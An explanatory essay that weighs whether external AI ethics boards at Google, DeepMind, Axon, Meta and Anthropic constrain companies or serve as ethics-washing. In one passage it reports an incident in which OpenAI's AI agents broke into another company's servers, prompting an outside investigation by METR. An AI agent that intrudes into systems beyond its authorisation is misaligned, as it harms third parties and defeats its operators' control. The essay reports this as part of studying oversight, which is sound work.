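# Do external AI ethics boards provide real oversight of companies, or ethics-washing?

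## What is an AI ethics board, and what does the charge of ethics-washing say?

An AI ethics board is a body that a company sets up to review the ethics or risks of its AI work, with some or all of its members drawn from outside the company. Companies began forming such boards in the 2010s, alongside published principles, in-house ethics teams and coalitions such as the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Public anger over scandals drove much of this. Green (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, lists these scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data and Google's work on drone footage for the US Department of Defense. A survey that Green cites counted two prominent statements of AI principles from 2014 and sixteen from 2018.

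Ethics-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means using ethical language or institutions to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Critics apply the term to principles, research grants and in-house philosophers as well as boards.

### What a board can do, and what would show that it matters

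Boards differ most in what they can make a company do. Advisory boards can only issue recommendations, which the company is free to ignore. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which the company announced in March 2019 and scrapped about a week later, was one. Other boards make binding decisions on cases, which the company has committed itself by charter, contract or law to carry out. Facebook made such a commitment when it set up its Oversight Board to rule on disputed posts. The rarest power is to choose directors. A company's board of directors has legal authority over it and can dismiss its chief executive, so a body that elects directors can in principle influence everything the company does, though only indirectly. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees hold no financial stake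 in the company.

The outcome of a conflict with the company is better evidence of a board's influence than the powers in its charter. A board may never use a strong power, while an adviser who can publish may cause a company real trouble. A board has constrained a company if the company gave up something it wanted because of the board, and the board survived the disagreement. Survival matters because a board that managers can dissolve the first time it refuses them can refuse them at most once. A concession the company was going to make anyway is not evidence of constraint.

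This test is demanding, and somewhat unfair to boards that work by deterrence. An engineer who drops a project because the board would never approve it leaves no record of a dispute. Still, a board that has worked for years without visibly constraining the company has little evidence against the charge of ethics-washing.

### How voluntary ethics can displace law

Wagner objects that ethics takes the place of regulation. When a government is under pressure to do something about a technology but is unable or unwilling to write rules, ethics is an easier option. Companies can adopt it quickly, officials can point to it, and the demand for rules weakens somewhat. In Wagner's phrase, ethics becomes the new "industry self-regulation", meaning rules and checks that an industry sets for itself without legal compulsion.

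He gives two examples. At a conference, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. The same speaker blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis, as if being ethical were separate from obeying the law.

The other example is the European Commission, which in 2018 planned AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, and Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation, since restating its rights as guidance turns rights that people can enforce in court into aims that companies may or may not honour. He calls the result "potential fundamental rights". The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not say what would trigger it, so companies would apparently have to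 break the guidelines often and publicly before they became binding, which would give anyone who wanted binding rules a reason to hope for violations.

Wagner does not conclude that ethics is useless. He separates "thin" from "thick" approaches and sets six minimum conditions for a thick one:

1. It involves all relevant stakeholders, early and regularly.
2. It provides a mechanism for independent oversight from outside, which need not be public.
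3. It makes its decisions transparently, so that others can see the reasons for them.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
5. It does not let ethics stand in for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

An external board can supply the second of these directly and help with the first and third. But the list doesn't require the company to obey the board. A firm could satisfy all six conditions, hear its board's objection, publish its reasons for disagreeing and go ahead. The conditions are therefore better for exposing decorative arrangements than for identifying effective ones. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI later tried to fill this gap with a paper on how to design a board.

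### Bietti's case against washing, and against bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticizes both companies and their critics. She gives the full argument in a longer 2021 version. There she first distinguishes the instrumental value ethical work has if it leads to good results from the intrinsic value it has if it is a sincere inquiry into what is right. She then asks whether ethics inside companies has either.

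Bietti's first premise is that a company's ethics work produces few good results for society. The company commissions the work, pays for it and makes the final decision, so the work serves the existing business. Apple barred its in-house philosopher from public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, but Bietti attributes the change to political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to the company's ethics process. If an IBM board had asked for the same step a month earlier, it would have looked responsible for the change and could easily have received credit it had not earned.

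The second premise is that the inquiry is not free. Bietti focuses on which questions the people involved may ask, rather than on their motives, which are often good. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than Black people. An ethicist may be allowed to recommend correcting the error but not to ask whether the police should have the system at all, which is the most important question.

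Bietti's third premise is supposed to hold even if the first two fail. A board that does some good may still persuade the public that a contested practice is now acceptable, and so narrow the debate. She thinks Facebook's Oversight Board draws attention to the removal of posts and away from the algorithms that determine what users see, while protecting the company from courts and legislators.

She concludes from these premises that corporate ethics is largely a façade, and that reform has to start mainly outside companies and be funded mainly by others. She allows for exceptions and accepts that self-regulation can be welcome where a public agency would regulate badly.

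The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is weakest where a company has given up the final decision. Bietti's evidence for that premise comes mostly from employees and internal bodies. A company that adopts a charter making an outside body's decisions binding is trying to change the condition she describes. Whether such attempts succeed is an empirical question, and she offers a prediction that can be checked, which is that strong demands, such as red lines on the use of AI in policing, can "hardly" start with a company's own ethics board.

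Bietti argues that dismissing ethics altogether, which she calls ethics bashing, is also a mistake, and she finds three errors in it. Some critics treat ethics as a rival to law. Others confuse it with the self-interested politics of the companies that invoke it, or separate it from social justice as though justice were not a moral idea. Her main reply is that condemning ethics-washing is itself a moral argument, since anyone who says that a company wrongs the public by faking concern needs moral reasoning to defend that claim. The people who write and apply laws make moral choices too, and moral reasoning may lead to the conclusion that voluntary commitments are inadequate and binding law is necessary.

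This seems right as philosophy, but it does less to settle the practical dispute. The lawyer Paul Nemitz, one of her targets, had asked which problems of AI can safely be left to ethics and which need enforceable rules. A legislator deciding whether to wait for a company's voluntary board faces that question however law and morality are related.

### Does the charge require intent, and could anything refute it?

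The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), in slides for a panel at the European Parliament, defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates "in order to" delay, avoid or substitute for regulation. Under this definition, such debates count as ethics-washing only if that is their purpose. The technologist Robin Berjon also reserves "washing" for deliberate conduct, and uses "ethicswishing" for the belief that a commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology are sufficient qualifications.

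Bietti thinks intentions are the wrong thing to focus on, and Green proposes judging technology ethics by who gets to define it and what it changes in practice. In 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre, and Metzinger said that nobody believed the gift was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, also set intentions aside in defending the money, replying in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives.

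Lütge is right about this much, though the point can hurt companies as easily as help them. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive without internal documents, and motives are usually mixed, since a firm may want a board both to quiet its critics and to learn something. Even a board founded cynically can stop a product, but a company's sincerity doesn't protect the public if its board stops nothing.

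Leaving intent aside, the charge of ethics-washing includes claims that differ greatly in how easily they can be tested. The claim that a board changes nothing is easy to refute in principle, because one clear case of a board constraining its company would disprove it for that company. The claim that boards delay regulation is harder to test, because it depends on what would have happened without them. Evidence for it would be lobbyists or lawmakers citing a board as a reason to hold off on regulation, while a board publicly asking for regulation would be some evidence against it.

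Bietti's third premise is the weakest. If a board's failures show that it is a façade, and its successes make the façade more convincing, then no record could count in the board's favour. Critics can defend the premise by naming what the board crowded out, such as a bill that stalled or an investigation that an agency dropped. Without such evidence, it is a perhaps reasonable suspicion but a poor basis for judging any particular board.

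More recent criticism targets the critics themselves. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that challenging superficial ethical labels is not enough. He warns that criticising AI can let people obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. While Bietti defended moral philosophy against its detractors, Harcourt worries that accusing others lets critics feel blameless.

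### The European expert group and its missing red lines

Metzinger's own accusation concerned the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, not a company's board. The Commission had appointed the group's 52 members, including Metzinger, to write the guidelines that Wagner had criticised in advance. In his slides, Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He lists only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also count members from lobbying associations as industry representatives, which brings the total to 26, half the group.

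The group gave Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops they had a list, which included:

- research on autonomous weapons;
- the scoring of citizens;
- automated identification of people by facial recognition;
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term itself. The final text of April 2019 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "tensions" to be weighed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, named as a driving force the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

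Not every deletion fits the story of industry pressure. A section on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness, also disappeared after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Metzinger's verdict was also more mixed than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm" and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on their subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with some unsuccessful drafting, shared both the disappointment and the praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

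Regulation did follow. The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, and the expert group's own policy recommendations of June 2019 had asked for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The Act only partly covers the rest of Metzinger's list. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. It does not apply to military systems.

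The ethics debate did not prevent a law, which refutes the strongest version of Metzinger's charge, but it may have delayed one. Almost six years passed between the guidelines and the first bans, though nobody can say how long the wait would have been without the debate. Klöver and Fanta report one specific delay, in November 2018, when the group broke off its discussion of legislation because it feared finishing the ethics guidelines late.

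By 2020 the complaint had changed from ethics taking the place of law to lawmakers going ahead without much regard for the ethicists. That February, the Commission published its plans for regulating AI without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, welcomed the proposal to assess high-risk systems before sale but concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

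The episode illustrates a risk in how company boards are chosen and how their documents are drafted. A public authority appointed the group, but industry held half the seats, and that was apparently enough to get a term it disliked removed. A company that picks every member of its own board starts with more control than industry had in that group.

### Dismissals inside the companies

Critics also point to how companies have treated their own ethics and safety staff. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bietti writes that Google fired Gebru for an internal letter about managers' resistance to publishing the paper. Google said that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. It also said the paper had ignored relevant research.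 Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential documents out of the company in breach of its policies.

Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during a round of about 10,000 job cuts. The company said it remained committed to responsible AI and had added staff for that work elsewhere, including in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules.

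In May 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. In October 2024 it closed a second team, which had worked on readiness for advanced AI, and moved its members to other groups.

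OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 bears more directly on outside oversight. On October 1, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. An Associated Press report on October 9, published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gave both sides. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and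 said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

None of these people sat on an external board, so their cases cannot show that external boards are a sham. The cases are also a skewed sample, because a safety team that quietly wins an argument does not make the news. In the Google and 2026 cases, the two sides still disagree about the cause. The cases do show that internal critics are vulnerable, because their employer controls their jobs, their budgets and whether their team exists. That is a reason to give some oversight to people who do not depend on the company for a salary, although a company can also close an external board.

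The OpenAI case raises another problem, which is that even independent reviewers depend on insiders for information. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If they are right, any outside reviewer of OpenAI will learn less, however independent its members are and whatever its charter allows.

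## Have boards that could only advise changed what companies did?

At least one advisory board has changed what a company did. Axon, which makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police, kept face recognition off its cameras for more than six years after its ethics board advised against it in 2019. In 2022 Axon overrode the same board on armed drones, and most of the members resigned. Google closed its outside council before it could advise on anything. DeepMind never named the members of its ethics board. It also had a health panel that published its findings, but the panel ended in a reorganisation.

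### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, introduced its eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Walker offered the members no say over any product and did not promise that Google would respond to their advice.

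Acquisti withdrew within days, writing that he didn't believe the council was "the right forum". On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over views they called anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council could not function as Google had wanted and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

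Experts outside Google disagreed about what had gone wrong, and MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected their explanations. Some blamed the choice of members. Patrick Lin, who runs an ethics group at Cal Poly, noted that the council had only one philosopher and asked what people would think of a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Ellen Pao, founder of Project Include, faulted Google for not telling the members who else would be on the council. Others thought the council was too weak to matter, whoever its members were. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with the authority to reject projects, and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel standing in the way of the market.

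Some members defended the project. James wrote in the Washington Post that she had wanted to help Google make AI more responsible and had met with hostility. Bryson regretted the closure in a blog post titled "What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC".

The quarrel over James explains why the council ended when it did, but not why Google dismissed the other remaining members when its staff had asked it to remove only her. Closing the council was probably the easiest option, since keeping James would have prolonged the revolt and removing her would have started another. Google had made the council no promises that would have made it hard to close.

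Google's employees did more to change the company's conduct than its advisory council, ATEAC, could have. In 2018 they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image analysis that could make drone strikes more accurate. Google said it would not renew the contract and published the AI Principles that ATEAC was later meant to help apply. Those principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. An advisory council could not have prevented that, though it could have objected in public.

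### DeepMind's unnamed board and its open panel

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board. Neither company ever published the members' names, and outsiders cannot tell what the board discussed or whether the companies followed its advice. The founders apparently wanted a stronger guarantee, since they spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given DeepMind more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that those talks had failed.

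DeepMind was much more open about its health business. In 2016 it appointed a panel of independent reviewers for DeepMind Health, the unit that worked with British hospitals. The panel had its own budget, could commission outside audits, and published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. It came closer to Wagner's conditions for serious ethics work than anything else Google or DeepMind had set up.

The unit's worst failure, the sharing of patient data that Wagner cited, began before the panel existed. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind the records for an app that detects kidney injury. The Information Commissioner, a regulator with legal powers, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. The panel published its first report the same week. It could examine the arrangement and comment on it, but by then DeepMind had held the data for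 well over a year.

In its second report in June 2018, the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if its parent company told it to break its promises. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google and that the panel would end. The reviewers had identified the right risk but had no power to stop the reorganisation that abolished their panel. The company therefore deserves little credit for its openness, although patients did learn things from the reports that they would not have learned otherwise.

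### Axon's board and the advice it followed

Axon's ethics board lasted four years, and the company took some of its advice and refused some. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how it worked. Axon chose the initial members in 2018, and by 2019 there were eleven, from computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. They advised on new products but could not approve or reject them. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. New York University's Policing Project, whose director Barry Friedman sat on the board, provided its staff and received $20,000 from Axon towards the cost.

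Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with its ethics board before launching it, and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. One board member served as an ombudsperson whom employees could approach with concerns. The members reported that Axon had never refused them information. They had to sign non-disclosure agreements to get this access, which outside reviewers often lack.

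Those agreements make the board's influence hard to measure. Members could discuss products that Axon had made public, but they had to keep confidential the details of any product the company dropped during development. The public record probably understates the influence of a board under such terms, because its members can't discuss some of the products they stopped.

Most of the people Axon invited from civil liberties and racial justice groups declined to join the board, some partly because the agreements required secrecy. In April 2018 about forty organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, urged the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical. They argued that no safeguard could make it acceptable, because errors could be fatal and would mostly affect particular groups.

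The board described each proposed use, then weighed its likely benefits and drawbacks and considered design choices that might improve the balance. Searching for people with open warrants, for instance, could be useful, but the vast majority of warrants are for low-level offences and the databases have large racial disparities. In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology would have to be far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders before anyone deployed it. Even then, the board would only reconsider whether its use could be ethical. It also opposed adoption anywhere without an open, democratic process.

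Axon's ethics board recommended that the company commit to not developing "face matching", which compares a face with a database of known people. The board did not object to software that only detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes a statement in which Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the recommendation, but only "at this time".

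Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so it cancelled nothing. But Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, recalls that police agencies wanted the feature, which suggests that Axon gave up sales. Axon's main rival, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it too could put face recognition on body cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively, citing its own ethical principles. This weakens the case for the board's influence. According to the AP report, carried by Sentinel Colorado, pressure from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and the big technology companies to pause. The board was probably one cause among several, though it gave its advice a year before the protests over George Floyd's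 murder made such pauses common.

Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool that collected data from social media sites may be better evidence, though it attracted less attention. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw it. Axon seems to have given up something it had already built, and the board carried on afterwards. The statement also lists Axon's support for legislation on licence plate readers and its creation of a Community Advisory Coalition. The departing members had an interest in showing that their work had mattered, but they were leaving in protest and had no reason to flatter Axon. They added that the company had rejected their advice on other occasions.

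### The Taser drone

The board's relationship with Axon broke down over a drone armed with a Taser. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, the board had studied the idea for more than a year. Axon proposed a limited pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The members voted 8–4 against the pilot a few weeks before June 2022. They knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

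On 24 May a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would be placed in schools and other public places and linked to cameras streaming in real time. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against persistent surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board. Axon's own principles required that consultation, but the board had no remedy if Axon skipped it.

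The board criticised the plan publicly, and on 6 June nine members announced their resignations. They wrote that they had lost faith in Axon as a "responsible partner". Smith paused the project at about the same time.

Accounts differ on how many people sat on the board and how many resigned. The board listed eleven members in 2019. The Markup and Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, count twelve in 2022, which fits the 8–4 vote. The AP reported in 2025 that Friedman and seven others resigned, but nine people signed the statement.

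### Did the board cause the pause, or did publicity?

Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) argues that it took the resignations of nine board members to make Axon reconsider. Smith gave a different explanation, saying that he had meant to start a conversation and that the response had given him a "deeper appreciation" of the issues.

The order of events does not settle the matter. Barrett dates Smith's statement to Sunday 5 June, before the members published theirs, while MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* dates it to the Monday. But Smith regretted in the statement that some members had "chosen to withdraw", so he already knew about at least some of the resignations.

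Axon also faced plenty of pressure from outside the board. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group, had urged people to ask Smith hard questions during a public session on Reddit, and afterwards thanked both them and the board. One of EFF's lawyers had sat on the board in a personal capacity, so the group was not a detached observer. Its campaign also drew on the board's objections, so it is hard to treat publicity as a separate cause. The members' dissent was a particularly damaging part of the bad publicity because Axon had chosen them for their judgement.

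It seems clear that the private vote did not stop Smith. He backed down only after the dispute became public, and the board contributed to that through its members' reputations and their freedom to speak. A board can use resignation as leverage only once. Axon also gave up little by pausing, since Friedman thought the drone was a couple of years away even on the company's most optimistic timeline.

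The drone case fails the test of whether a company gave something up and its board survived. Axon paused its drone project, but three-quarters of the board left and the company did not rebuild it.

### The successor council and the drone deals

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders to advise on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that its operating principles and reports were not on the company's website. The old board's reports also appeared to be gone from the site. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to abandon the drone, complained that Smith still had not committed to heeding the new council's advice.

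The former members kept working without Axon and published a report on Taser drones in January 2023. They called for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision behind every use of force. They also warned that operators who see people as figures on a screen may use force more readily. Axon had no obligation to respond to the report, as it had had none to follow the members' advice when they were on its board.

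Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. By then it had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, and it told The Markup that the concept was still at an early stage.

In November 2026 Axon announced a much larger deal, a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio. *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) describes the deal as deepening an existing partnership. Axon will become Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies plan to expand the use of drones as first responders to emergencies.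 This plan does not involve arming the drones, and the investment does not show that Axon has gone back on the pause, but Axon would have a much bigger drone business if it ever did.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

The board's main achievement lasted until 2 December 2025, when Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers took part. The software compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or otherwise high-risk, and a second list of 724 people with serious warrants. It did not alert officers on the street to matches, and trained colleagues reviewed them later.

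In his post that day, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a launch. He argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that rules for overseeing it were clearer. He promised that a person would check every match and that Axon would tune the system to err toward missing people on the list rather than wrongly identifying others. He mentioned advice from the new council but not the board whose recommendation he had accepted in 2019, and he presented the earlier pause as the company's own decision.

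Axon's comments to the AP make it doubtful that the technology met the old board's conditions. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy disproportionately for people with darker skin. Equal performance across races was one of the board's conditions for reconsidering the technology. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that it had "found an agency willing to go ahead" with the trial without a debate by legislators.

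If the board had remained in place, it could have said publicly whether its conditions had been met, though Axon might still have overruled it. Without the board, Axon alone decided when its promise no longer applied, as the words "at this time" in the promise had always allowed.

Outside scrutiny came mostly from public bodies, and they disagreed. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the Edmonton police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. The police said they did not need her approval for a trial, but McLeod replied that the law has "no exception" for trials (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). The civilian Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. McLeod was still reviewing the project in April 2026 (Taproot Edmonton, *Headlines*, 2026).

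By then CBC News had obtained documents about the trial. A fault had stopped the matching for a week, and the software came from the Israeli company Corsight AI, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab argued that the trial had no legal basis. She also called it probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, in remarks quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). The police commission's chair disputed her legal argument and expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further step.

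In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced its next body camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The company described its advisory council as independent and said the council guides the design of its products. Axon did not list face recognition among the camera's features, but it said the extra power would also support AI features it has yet to develop.

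## Does a better-designed board with binding powers constrain a company?

Bad design seems to explain some of what went wrong at Google and Axon. Google chose council members its own staff would not accept, and Axon could skip a consultation that its principles required. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a far stronger charter. The board has reversed many of Meta's decisions on individual posts and persuaded the company to change some of its rules. But it did not stop Meta's biggest policy change in recent years, and Meta decides how much money the board gets.

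### Five choices for a company setting up a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list the design choices for an AI company that wants a board to reduce the risks its systems pose to society. They focus more on harm to large groups of people, especially threats to their lives, than on the company's own legal or reputational risks. They think the right design depends on the company, so they don't recommend a single model.

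The most basic design choice is what the board is responsible for. It could advise the company's leaders on research, partnerships and investors, interpret the company's ethical principles, prepare for extreme risks, or choose some of the directors. It could also review models before release, when the company can still prevent harm. Schuett and colleagues consider release decisions one of the most important points to intervene. But a review would achieve little if the board's members lacked technical knowledge or the company could ignore them.

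The company must also choose a legal structure for the board. Employees on an internal committee know how the company works and whom to ask, but managers can dismiss them or close the committee. Members of a separate legal entity, tied to the company by contract, can disagree more freely, but they learn less about the company, and more slowly. Such an entity could also serve several companies. The paper predicts that few companies will accept a strong external board, because it would limit their freedom.

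They conclude from the collapse of Google's council that a bad first set of appointments can destroy a board, so they suggest that a special committee choose the first members and the board choose their successors. They say that removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and that a disagreement over substance should never count as one. The boards they surveyed have between 5 and 22 members. Larger boards can hear more cases and draw on more backgrounds, but find it harder to agree.

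Voting and meeting rules can weaken a board without anyone noticing. If the quorum or required majority is too high, the board may be unable to act, and if it can meet only at the company's request, it can't respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues also point out that a "binding" decision may be hard to enforce. A company that breaks a contract with its board would typically have to pay compensation, but the board could not force it to comply. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because rights attached to a special class of shares are easier to enforce.

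Finally, a board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. A company that pays its board directly can use the budget to pressure it, so the authors prefer indirect funding and cite the trust that Meta funded several years in advance. Information is harder to secure because managers may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. The authors advise members to find employees they can trust and to check what they hear against audits.

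The main objection is that a company that can design its board well can also design it badly, or weaken it later. Schuett and colleagues have only a partial reply. Legal rights can make some commitments hard to undo. Where a board lacks those rights, its members can publish their decisions or resign, as most of Axon's board did, and employees and shareholders can add pressure. Schuett and colleagues don't claim that a board is enough, warning that there is "no silver bullet", and they offer no evidence that better-designed boards have reduced risk. Their paper is useful to a company that already wants oversight, but every safeguard in it needs the company's consent at the start.

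### From an appeal to a binding ruling

Schuett and colleagues count Meta's Oversight Board as an AI ethics board. Meta uses automated systems to find and remove posts, and some of the disputed posts are made with AI, though the board does not review AI models before release. The board has much of what the paper recommends, including a separate legal entity, protected members and advance funding. Its record is therefore a fair test of how much design can achieve.

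The bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) issued in June set out how a case proceeds. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave one up must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then has fifteen days to appeal to the board. Staff sort the appeals, and a committee of board members chooses which to hear. Meta can also refer difficult cases. A panel of five, with at least one member from the region most affected, considers the user's statement and Meta's reasons and can consult outside experts. The whole board reviews the panel's draft and can vote to send the case to a new panel. The board aims to decide within 90 days of announcing a case, or 30 if it is urgent.

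Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down, as the binding ruling required, but refused the board's nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts.

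Other limits matter as much. The board can't hear cases about private messages, WhatsApp or Marketplace listings, and Meta can refuse information requests it considers unnecessary. The cases concern individual posts and, since a recent pilot, accounts. They don't directly concern the algorithms that determine how many people see a post, which was Bietti's complaint.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back what it has paid in. A company owned by the trust pays the members and staff. The board picks its own new members, whom the trustees formally appoint, and no one can remove a member because of a ruling. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to take away a power it has granted. These rules protect the board well against interference in particular cases, but Meta selects the trustees and decides on future funding after reading the trust's reports.

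### Few rulings and many recommendations

Meta's Oversight Board rules on a tiny share of the disputes that reach it. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the board made more than 200 binding rulings in roughly five years. Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter* reports that users sent it more than 250,000 appeals in the third quarter of 2022 alone. Even if Meta obeys every ruling, almost nobody who appeals will get one, so the board's wider influence depends on its recommendations.

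Meta's Oversight Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of them. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) cites the same figure from the board's own five-year report.

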